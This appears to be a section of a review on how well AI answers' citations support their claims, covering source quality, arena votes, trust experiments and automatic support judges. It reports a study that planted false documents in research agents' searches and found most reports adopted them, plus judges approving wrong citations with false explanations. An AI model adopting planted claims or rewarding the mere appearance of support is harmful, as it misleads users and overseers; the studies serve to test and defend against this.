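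Vykopal and colleagues used an automatic judge to check two things that a support rating combines: whether any cited page supported each claim in an answer, and whether a page from a credible website did. For GPT-5, 84.5% of claims had support, and 75.5% had support from a credible site. The gap was wider on local topics, where the figures were 82.7% and 63.9%. These gaps are only approximate, because the judge scored the two kinds of support separately. For another assistant, Qwen Chat, more claims even had credible support than had any support on three of the five topics.

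Most of the gap came from websites with middling ratings or none. Only about 2% of GPT-5's citations went to poorly rated sites, but it cited around 20 sources per conversation, so 15% of its conversations included a disinformation source. Qwen Chat cited poorly rated sites about half as often, but when it did, they supported around 60% of the factual claims in the answer. So even when bad citations are rare on average, a few answers can depend mostly on bad sources.

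Machine-written pages are more common. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read. The share ranged from 7.3% of ChatGPT's citations to 27.8% of Copilot's.

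The real share may be higher. On 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, the detector missed 31%. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, and flagged no human-written ones, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written. The study did not check the pages' accuracy, and AI-written pages aren't necessarily false. But a page that a model wrote from other pages is not an independent source, so a rater who finds the same statement on several such pages may be seeing one mistake repeated.

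### Research agents given false documents

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when a research agent finds a credible-looking document that is wrong. They used 100 research tasks, each with one false conclusion that they had checked against authoritative records, and 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions. They made the documents available only through the agents' own searches, not on the open web. The agents were two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three language models. An agent failed only if its final report endorsed the false conclusion; mentioning it did not count as failure.

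With one false document, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of their reports on average, compared with none when there was no false document. This shows that the documents caused the errors, though the zero is unsurprising because an agent would be unlikely to reach such a specific falsehood by itself. More documents made little difference, with the average peaking at 61.0% with three, so the agents evidently didn't need a second source before accepting a claim.

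Timing mattered far more. The agents adopted the document's conclusion 40.5% of the time when it arrived before the research began, and 85.5% of the time when it arrived just before they wrote the report. When the document arrives early, later reading probably displaces some of the false information, but agents about to write do no more reading.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, tested separately, adopted the false conclusion 27% of the time with one document and 54% with three that appeared to come from high-authority institutions. When the three documents appeared to come from low-authority institutions, the rate was 8%. So Gemini usually avoided being misled by weak sources, but it seems to have identified them largely by appearance.

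Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five language models, each with a search tool, had all labeled it misleading, so the selection guaranteed that every model could identify every document. But three of the five models also ran the open-source agents. When writing reports, these models often treated the documents as true, even though they had labeled the same documents misleading when asked to check them.

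The researchers tested two defences on DeerFlow, which adopted the false conclusions in 60% to 76% of its reports when it had neither. Telling the agent to treat information as unverified until it found corroboration lowered the rate to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report instead lowered it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, the rate was 15% for the best model but 62% for the worst, possibly because the checking agent searched the same material and found the false document again.

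The study measured how agents respond to a false document, not how often they encounter one, and apart from Gemini it tested only open-weight models. It did not collect ratings of whether the evidence supported the claims, but a report that quotes a false document accurately would pass that check.

### Why a list of trusted sources is only a partial answer

An overseer could accept only evidence from websites on an approved list. This would keep out known propaganda sites, but the existing lists cover little of what AI systems cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 366,087 citations from AI search tools to 83,533 different websites. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets. Published quality ratings covered 1,283 of those outlets, which received about 81% of the news citations, or roughly 7% of all citations. The rated outlets were mostly good,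 so these lists are most complete for the sources that pose the least risk.

About 97% of the machine-written pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos found came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. AI search tools cited most websites only once, and probably nobody has rated sites that obscure. An overseer who accepts unrated sites lets the doubtful pages back in, but rejecting them all also excludes many sound sources, especially on local subjects, where a small site may be the only one with the answer.

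Lists also rate whole websites, although a claim depends on a single passage. A retracted paper may be in a journal that any list would rate as reliable, and a respected newspaper's archive contains many statements that were true when printed but no longer are. Vykopal and colleagues add that the ratings reflect regional and cultural views about which media deserve trust.

### What raters can tell from a title and a few sentences

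GopherCite's raters saw only a quotation and a page title from each source. Raters can sometimes recognise the kind of text from these, such as the plot of a novel, but they usually can't tell who wrote it, when, whether the publisher checks facts, or whether a journal has since withdrawn it.

Opening the cited page would not always help. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) looked for signs of credibility on health pages that ChatGPT had cited. Of these pages, 64.7% named no author, 60.8% listed no references, and 40.7% either had no visible date or were dated before 2020.

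People who lack this information look for substitutes. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents for each claim. The researchers removed the sources' names and told participants to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable. Many complained that they couldn't fully trust documents without a source. Some tried to work out the source from the format, the language and, most often, the use of statistics.

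One participant wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". None of the documents named a source, so the numbers alone must have made the documents seem respectable. Written comments like this don't show how common it is for raters to trust numbers this way, or how often it changed a verdict. But it is a poor habit for a rater, because a false page can contain precise figures as easily as a true one.

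Naming the source may not be enough to fix this. In Yang's data, users could see which outlets each answer cited, but in 1,534 comparisons between two answers, their preferences were not significantly related to the quality of the news sources. However, nearly all of those sources were good, so users had few bad ones to react to.

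## How citations sway people who do not check them

GopherCite's raters saw the quotation and had instructions to judge it. Careful raters often disagree about what a passage supports, but they have read it before judging. Someone using an AI search tool usually sees only an answer with numbers or links after its sentences. The links suggest that evidence exists, but the user has to open them to read it. If that user votes for the answer, the vote may reflect the evidence or merely the presence of links.

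Developers collect a lot of feedback from people who may not have checked the citations. On websites called arenas, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers rank models by these votes and train reward models on them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, point out that projects collecting such preferences often don't specify how people should judge the answers. A reward model trained on those preferences then learns to favor whatever the voters cared about.

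### What voters in Search Arena rewarded

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four AI search engines. The engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggested that users were not rewarding accurate citations.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected far more data. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 people from 136 countries put their own questions to AI models with web search. They saw two answers side by side, with clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references. At any point they could vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". About half of the 24,069 conversations include a vote.

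To find out whether voters cared whether the cited pages supported the claims, the researchers had a language model split each answer in about 780 conversations into claims and pair each claim with the web page cited for it. The model then read the page and labelled it as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers counted the citations of each kind in every answer and related the counts to the votes.

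They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse choices between two options. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the general strengths of the two AI models, and let *d* be the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of supporting citations. Then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *γd*)</sup>).

Fitting the formula to the votes gives a strength for each AI model and a coefficient *γ* for the feature. If *γ* is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than we would expect from the models' strengths alone. Researchers normalise *d*, so one unit is typically one standard deviation of the difference, not one citation.

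The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, one more unit of either kind raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

These numbers don't prove that voters ignored the sources. Voters preferred longer answers (the coefficient for length was 0.33), which have room for more citations of every kind. The researchers don't appear to have controlled for length when they compared supporting and irrelevant citations, so the coefficients for both kinds of citation may partly reflect that preference.

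Normalising also hides the effect of a single citation. Suppose the standard deviation is four for supporting citations and two for irrelevant ones. Then each supporting citation has an effect of about 0.07 and each irrelevant one about 0.14, so padding an answer with irrelevant citations would sway people more than adding the same number of supporting ones. If the standard deviations were swapped, a supporting citation would have about twice the effect of an irrelevant one.

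Some of the "irrelevant" pages also came close to supporting the claim. Miroyan and colleagues found citations to loosely related pages and claims that differed slightly from what the page said. The labelling model had to choose between support, contradiction and complete irrelevance, so it had no label for a page that nearly supported the claim. A voter who skimmed such a page might well have accepted it.

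Voters slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia (−0.07). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. In votes from the same dataset, Yang found no significant association with either the quality or the political leaning of the cited news outlets.

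Whether the citations caused the preferences matters less to an overseer who wants to train on these votes, because a reward model learns correlations. If irrelevant citations correlate with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, training on the votes will do little to teach the model to distinguish them.

### Why researchers voted differently

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method and got a different result. Its voters were researchers with questions about the scientific literature. The project gave an hour of training to 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications, and it also accepted votes from the wider research community. It had 20,832 votes by January 2026. A language model labelled the citations in both answers for a sample of 3,000 votes.

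Supporting citations were associated with winning (0.155), while citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim were associated with losing (−0.154). The total number of citations hardly mattered (0.039).

Zhao and colleagues compare their coefficients directly with those from Search Arena. Assuming that both use the same scale, the coefficients translate into these chances of winning against an equally strong model:

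| One unit more of | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 57% | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 57% | 46% (includes contradicting ones) |
| Citations of any kind | 55% | 51% |
| Length | 58% | 54% |

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the negative coefficient, since a researcher is more likely to notice that a paper has nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. A researcher may also recognise a false claim without opening the cited paper, and false claims probably have bad citations more often than true ones. The coefficient therefore doesn't prove that the voters read the papers.

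The researchers' votes were probably less random too. A second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time, while experts agreed with Search Arena's users only 68% of the time when the team left out ties. But purely random votes would shrink all the coefficients towards zero rather than give irrelevant citations a positive one.

The way the two projects supplied sources may matter as much as expertise. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so an answer with many citations often came from a system that had found more material. One of Perplexity's models won 64% of its contests with a large search setting and 58% with a medium one. Voters may have liked the fuller answers rather than the irrelevant citations that came with them. SciArena removes this advantage by giving both models the same 30 passages from papers, so their answers differ only in how they use those passages.

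Presentation seems a weaker explanation. SciArena's software removed formatting such as bold text and put all citations in one style at the ends of sentences. Search Arena randomly varied its citation style and found no significant effect on votes.

The labels also differ, because Zhao and colleagues merged irrelevant and contradicting citations. Their negative coefficient might therefore come mainly from contradictions, which an expert would find easier to spot. Nobody can separate these explanations using the published coefficients, because voters, questions and sources all changed at once. A useful test would give ordinary users and researchers the same pairs of answers, written from the same sources.

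### More sources but fewer citations

Hou and colleagues show how much the statistical controls can matter. They reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's votes and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which annotators with PhD-level training judged answers to scientific questions. Annotators in both datasets could look up the cited sources. Hou and colleagues controlled for length and for how much content one answer had that the other lacked.

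They also separated the number of citations from their diversity. Diversity is the entropy −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers three times each, with 12 citations instead of 4. So if two answers are equally diverse, the one with more citations tends to repeat its sources more.

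With these controls, people preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA, the figures were +11.7 and −6.5 points, but these estimates are imprecise because they come from only 169 comparisons.

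Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive effect of citation count in votes from the same platform. The sign probably changed because citation count was no longer a proxy for length, content or the range of sources. Search Arena's coefficients might change just as much under the same controls, so the near-equality of 0.29 and 0.27 is less reliable than it looks.

ResearchQA's annotators also penalised mismatched references, which are numbers in the text with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cites. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The penalty is sensible, since a mismatch can be a sign of an invented source. But a reader can spot a mismatch without opening any source, and an invented source with a matching number would escape the penalty. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the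 sources supported the claims, so their results concern preferences about how citations look.

### Experiments with citations chosen at random

In arena votes, citations and answers vary together, but an experiment can change only the citations and keep the answers comparable. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people on Prolific to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were at most three sentences long. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five.

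Some of the participants who saw citations got links to the top results of a Google search for the answer. The researchers call these links valid, although they did not check that the pages supported the answer. The others who saw citations got random links from earlier participants' questions. Both groups saw the citations only as numbers, such as [1], and had to hover over a number to see the web address.

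Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust nearly as much as five did, and the difference between the two was not significant.

Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their own estimates suggest that most of the increase disappeared. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so random citations would raise trust by only about 0.13 points over no citations.

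It is hard to see how the participants could have noticed the difference. They hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). If those answers alone accounted for the average loss of 0.27 points, they would have had to lose around 2.7 points each on average. But answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly below answers with no citations.

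Chance is probably part of the explanation. The researchers assigned each person to one condition but analysed that person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. This makes differences between the groups, including the main result about citations, look more certain than they are.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. The experiment can't show whether they checked because they already had doubts or lost trust because of what they found. Finding a random citation did not make people noticeably less trusting of later answers, so a system that attaches bad links may lose little trust even when someone notices them.

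*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence that whether citations are valid makes little difference to most people. In the experiment, 4,927 participants, representative of US adults, read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references increased both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and the increase was the same for valid references as for broken or invented ones. Each participant in this comparison saw both kinds, so differences between groups of people can't explain the result.

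The participants weren't asking their own questions, so they probably had less reason to check the references. References also raised trust more among people with less education, who would be common among an AI company's users but rare among SciArena's voters.

### How often people open the evidence

Opening a source takes effort, and people often don't do it. Warren and colleagues cite two earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues in which AI answers came with links to outside pages. Participants opened at least one source 22% to 28% of the time in one experiment, and about 7% of the time in the other, where the questions were about health.

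In a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, participants could reveal the evidence with one click on the same page as the AI's verdict. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants were also paid and had an explicit task, so the layout may not fully explain how often they looked. Still, the numbers are high enough to suggest that many people will look at evidence if doing so is easy.

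AI explanations made participants less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% when the AI explained how certain it was and 57% when it explained its verdict. The explanations quoted or summarised parts of the documents, so people may have felt that they had already seen what mattered. A chatbot's answer does much the same when it paraphrases its sources.

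Opening less evidence did not measurably hurt the participants' decisions. They accepted the AI's incorrect verdicts 32% of the time with explanations of its certainty, 39% with explanations of its verdict and 36% with no explanation. Reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the explanations referred to specific passages, which made errors easier to spot. Several participants wrote that they had caught mistakes in the AI's logic this way. Warren and colleagues warn that this may not work for longer documents, or for explanations that quote evidence out of context.

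How much people trust the AI also affects what they look at. Participants who trusted the system more relied less on the evidence and more on the explanations. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that people checked the answers they trusted less. Li and Aral, however, found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. They may have clicked to read further rather than to check a claim, so a click is only a rough sign that someone has compared the source with the answer.

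### How much checking it takes

A few voters who check the sources can give answers with supporting citations an advantage, but it takes more checkers to stop answers with useless citations from winning. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one cites a source that supports it and the other cites an irrelevant one. If 10% of voters open the sources and all choose the supported answer, while the rest split evenly, the supported answer wins 55% of the votes.

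Now suppose that one answer has a useless citation and the other has none. The 10% who check all reject the useless citation, but 60% of the others prefer the answer that has one. The answer with the useless citation wins 54% of the votes (0.9 × 0.6). More generally, if a share *c* of voters check and a share *w* of the rest prefer the answer with the citation, adding a useless citation wins votes as long as

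(1 − *c*) × *w* > 0.5.

If *w* is 60%, useless citations start to lose votes only when more than one voter in six checks them. If *w* is 55%, the threshold is one in eleven. The same group of voters can therefore prefer good citations to bad ones and bad citations to none.

Real voters won't be this consistent, but the calculation suggests that votes will depend on whether the sources support the answer only if enough voters open the sources or know the subject well enough to recognise a bad citation without opening it. The researchers who voted in SciArena had that knowledge, and because the answers drew on a shared set of papers, a long list of citations was not a sign of a better search. An arena open to everyone, with sources on outside pages, has neither advantage. Its votes are useful for learning which answers people like, but an overseer who doesn't know how many voters opened the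 sources should assume that the votes mostly reward the appearance of support.

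## What automatic judges learn from human support labels

Human ratings are expensive. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) quotes about $15 an hour for roughly 15 ratings. Developers therefore soon switch to an automatic support judge, such as the one Oumi built.

One way to build a judge is to train it on pairs of texts that people have already labelled. Let *y* be 1 if people marked the claim as supported and 0 if they did not. The model takes in the evidence and the claim and outputs a probability *p* that the label is 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

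−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when *p* is close to the label. The other way is to prompt a general-purpose language model with instructions, the claim and the evidence, and ask for a verdict. Developers often combine the two by prompting a model and then training it further on human labels, which is called fine-tuning.

A model trained on human support labels can reduce its loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, even if it never compares the claim with the evidence. The simplest shortcut, and the easiest to notice, is to always answer "supported". If raters approve 88% of claims, a judge that does this will agree with them 88% of the time.

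### Claims that give away their own labels

The best-studied shortcuts are annotation artifacts, patterns created by how the labels were collected that let a judge predict the label without the evidence. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found them in SNLI and MNLI, the two entailment datasets that ChaosNLI took its pairs from.

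To create SNLI, crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) looked at a photo caption and wrote three claims about it. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. Writing hundreds of these is tedious, and the workers fell into habits:

- **Entailment.** They made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least".
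- **Neutral.** They added a plausible detail, such as a reason or an adjective.
- **Contradiction.** They added a negation, or an activity that rules out the one in the caption, such as sleeping.

One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed claim was that there are "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral claim was that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she is not taking money for them. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

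Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each claim, without the caption. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test claims, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for guessing that way. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier had to combine many weak clues. Length was another clue, because neutral claims tended to be long and entailed ones short.

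Models that did see the caption seem to have relied on the same clues. The strongest of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the claims that the claim-only classifier had labelled correctly, and 72.7% on the rest. The last score is still about twice what guessing would achieve, so the model had learned something about comparing texts, but less than its overall score suggested.

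Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed claims and become a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### Where the artifacts appear

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that saw only the claim. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label.

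| Where the claims came from | Dataset | Claim-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote a claim for each label | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| | MNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| People labelled ready-made pairs | SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| | JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| | MPE | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| | ADD-1 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Software converted older datasets | SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
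| | FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| | DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains were generally much larger where people had written the claims on request. SPR was the exception, and there the claim-only model even beat the best published result. SPR includes claims such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most people would accept without any context, so general plausibility may account for much of the model's score.

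Replacing the crowd workers with language models makes the artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Claim-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written claims. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set.

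The models' claims also shared patterns with those written by people. A classifier trained only on human-written claims was right on 88% of GPT-4's claims, a higher rate than on new human-written ones. Both people and models used vague words such as "outdoors" for entailment and incompatible activities for contradiction. So a developer who generates training data with a language model can't assume that the crowd workers' patterns will disappear, and testing a judge on such data may hide the problem.

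### FEVER and the repair by contrasting evidence

These artifacts matter more for support ratings when the claims are about facts. FEVER is a large dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, each labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster et al., 2019) found that classifiers that saw only the claims performed competitively with the best systems that also saw the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model trained on the claims alone scored 61.5%, and one that also received the evidence scored 88.9%. Excluding claims labelled as lacking enough information, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%.

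Schuster and colleagues mainly blamed give-away phrases, such as "did not" and "failed to" in refuted claims. They also pointed to facts a language model retains from earlier training. A model that has learned when the subway opened doesn't need a passage to reject a claim that it opened in 1914.

Their repair was a test set in which the claim alone is useless. Take the claim that the subway opened in 1914, with a passage that gives 1904. The researchers would add a second passage that supports this claim, and a second claim that the first passage supports. This makes four pairs:

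| | Passage gives 1904 | Passage gives 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: 1904** | supported | refuted |
| **Claim: 1914** | refuted | supported |

A judge that ignores the passage must give the same verdict to both pairs in each row, even if it knows the real date, so it can be right on at most half of the pairs. Schuster and colleagues report that a leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7% on this test. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a fall from 85.6% to 55.1% for BERT, a widely used language model of the time.

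Changing the training method can recover part of the lost accuracy. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes training a second model on the claims alone and combining its predictions with the main model's during training. The main model then gains little from learning to predict labels from the claim alone. This raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points, to about 66%, which is still far below the scores on ordinary FEVER data.

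*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) changes the data instead. A small edit to a Wikipedia page can reverse whether it supports a claim. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), the VitaminC dataset uses pairs of passages with very similar wording, one of which supports a claim while the other contradicts it. Suppose an editor changes the number of stations on a city's page from 468 to 472. The old version contradicts the claim that the city has more than 470 stations, and the new version supports it. A judge can get both right only by using the number in the passage.

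This directly affects ratings of AI answers, because the automatic judge Bohnet and colleagues used to study attributed question answering was trained on six datasets, including SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and VitaminC.

### What carries over to ratings of model answers

When people rate a chatbot's answers, nobody writes claims to fit a label, so there is no obvious counterpart to the habits of the crowd workers who did write claims that way. A judge trained on such ratings is therefore unlikely to learn nearly as strongly that "not" means "unsupported". The closest comparison in Poliak and colleagues' results is the five datasets where people labelled ready-made pairs, and on three of them the claim alone did not help predict the label.

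But even claims that nobody wrote for a dataset can contain clues to their labels. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* also tests models on two datasets of real-world claims. A model trained on the claims alone did better on both than one that also saw a second text. The second text was not real evidence in either dataset, so unsurprisingly it didn't help. Still, the wording or subject of a claim evidently helped predict its label.

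Ratings of AI answers probably contain at least two clues of this kind: which system wrote the answer, and whether the claim matches what the judge learned in earlier training. In Malaviya and colleagues' data, GPT-4 without a search tool often cited pages with unrelated content, while systems that searched first usually cited something relevant. A judge trained on a mixture of these answers could learn to recognise each system's style and guess the rating from that. A judge could also approve familiar facts regardless of the quotation. It may then agree well with both raters and truth labels, but its approval gives no information about whether the evidence supports the claim. It will also fail on new or obscure facts, where an overseer most needs it.

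Automatic judges also learn raters' errors, because the labels contain them. If raters routinely overlook an added "said the report", a judge that also overlooks it will score better on those labels than one that flags it.

An overseer can check for such shortcuts by hiding the evidence from the judge during training and testing, as Poliak and colleagues did. If the judge still scores well above what it would get by always guessing the most common label, it can partly predict the labels from the claims alone. Its normal score then overstates how well it compares claims with evidence. This isn't always a flaw, since obscure claims are harder to support.

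### Accurate averages from unreliable verdicts

Bohnet and colleagues compared their automatic judge with the majority vote of five raters. Across the systems they tested, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. On individual questions, the correlation was "much lower and more variable", and they warned against relying on single verdicts.

Both results can be true because averaging hides errors. Suppose that, for every system, the judge approves 80% of the answers that people approve and 20% of the rest. Systems whose answers people approve 40%, 50% and 60% of the time then score 44%, 50% and 56%. The judge's scores rise in a straight line with people's approval rates, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the judge disagrees with people on one answer in five.

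In Bohnet and colleagues' results, the automatic judge put two systems in the right order but exaggerated the gap between them. The best of the main designs scored 66.3% from the judge and 65.5% from people. A system that produced its answer and the web address from memory scored 41.5% from the judge and 46.0% from people.

The errors were far less balanced on expert questions. Malaviya and colleagues ran the same type of judge on claims that their experts had rated. The experts agreed with 88% of its approvals (precision), but it approved only 38% of the claims they had found supported (recall). Recall was 74% for a system that searched Google and then answered, 17% for one that answered first and searched for evidence afterwards, and 2% for GPT-4 citing from memory. With differences that large, a comparison of these systems would partly measure which one's citations suited the judge.

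Many of the rejected claims failed because the judge required every detail to appear in the text. For example, it rejected a claim that calcium carbonate, an alkaline compound, raises the pH of swimming pool water, because the evidence stated only that alkalis do. The expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and approved the claim. The judge also had difficulty with claims that drew on two sources when each source supported only part of the claim.

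Fine-tuning on the experts' labels raised recall to 0.91 but lowered precision to 0.82. If experts would approve 60 of 100 claims, the fine-tuned judge would approve about 55 of those 60, along with about 12 that the experts would reject.

| Judge | Supported claims it approves | Unsupported claims it approves | Share it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 26% |
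| After fine-tuning | 55 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 67% |

After fine-tuning, the judge makes far fewer mistakes (17 instead of 40), and its overall score is much closer to the experts' 60%. But it also approves about four times as many unsupported claims. The fine-tuned judge is therefore better for estimating a system's support rate, though an overseer who acts on individual approvals might prefer the original if they can accept that it rejects most supported claims.

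Malaviya and colleagues also tried to predict whether claims were true. Their software split each claim into smaller facts, searched Google for three relevant passages per fact, and had a language model decide whether each fact was true. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.92 for true claims but only 0.12 for false ones, many of which the software missed. The overall score was still 0.84 because most of the claims were true, so it barely reflects the poor performance on false ones.

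### The details that judges miss

Li and colleagues combined seven datasets of human support labels into one benchmark. They balanced it so that half of the claims were supported, which means a judge that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on about 13,000 examples, averaged around 80% on the benchmark's scale, and GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored slightly lower. On the part drawn from Malaviya and colleagues' experts, no judge scored above 62%.

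The researchers went through 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes by hand and found that about 66% came from missing or misreading details. In one, the evidence said a man seemed to have been a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he had become a traitor. Human raters can also miss this kind of overclaim.

Another 26.8% came from differences in what the annotators and the judge had seen. Annotators had often read the whole web page, or earlier parts of the answer, while the judge received only a short extract. If the extract leaves out something an annotator relied on, the human label can look wrong to anyone who sees only the extract. A better model can't fix these errors, because the extract doesn't contain the information it would need. Some annotators were also answering a different question from the one the judge has to answer.

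Giving the judge more context did not easily fix its errors. When the researchers added the user's question to the input, the judge sometimes rejected a well-supported claim because it didn't answer the question. Stricter instructions mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built a much larger benchmark of 161,000 examples from databases of linked facts. To create a partly supported answer, they removed one of the facts the answer needed and had ChatGPT write up the rest as a citation. All 25 judges they tested were poor at recognising partial support before fine-tuning, but most of the language models scored above 90% in every category afterwards.

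That is a large improvement, and the fine-tuned judges also beat earlier ones on a different dataset, so they had learned more than the benchmark's quirks. The wording of a claim should also reveal little about its label, because the researchers altered the evidence instead of the claims. But ChatGPT wrote all the citations, and Proebsting and Poliak's results are a reason to check whether the citations alone reveal the label.

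### The right case but the wrong page

Newer models are very good at noticing that a source has nothing to do with a claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Lawyers often cite a particular page of an earlier case. Verma left the legal text unchanged and replaced either the cited case or only the page number. The models received the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page, and judged whether it supported the statement it was cited for.

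The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The figures for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on court opinions show how quickly an approval loses its value:

| Citation shown to GPT-5.4 | Share it approved | How much an approval multiplies the odds that a citation is valid |
|---|---|---|
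| Original citation | 86.9% | |
| Unrelated case | 0.2% | over 400 times |
| Another case from the same document | 9.7% | 9 times |
| Same case, wrong page | 40.2% | 2.2 times |

Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable by chance. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with 84% to 88% of the expected labels. That would explain some of the apparent misses, but probably not 40%.

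In one case, a court had quoted the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". The substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation with the false explanation that the page explicitly made a similar point. Around two-thirds of the wrong approvals Verma examined came with this kind of false explanation. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could easily find it convincing.

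The casino page came from the right case, so it was about the same dispute. Topical overlap like this passes for support partly because it predicts support well in ordinary data. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 training claims are supported. Of the other 500, 400 cite a passage on a different subject and 100 cite a passage on the right subject that doesn't back the claim. A judge that approves every passage on the right subject will be right 90% of the time without checking what any passage says about the claim. If a better search engine later finds a passage on the right subject for every claim, the same judge will approve them all.

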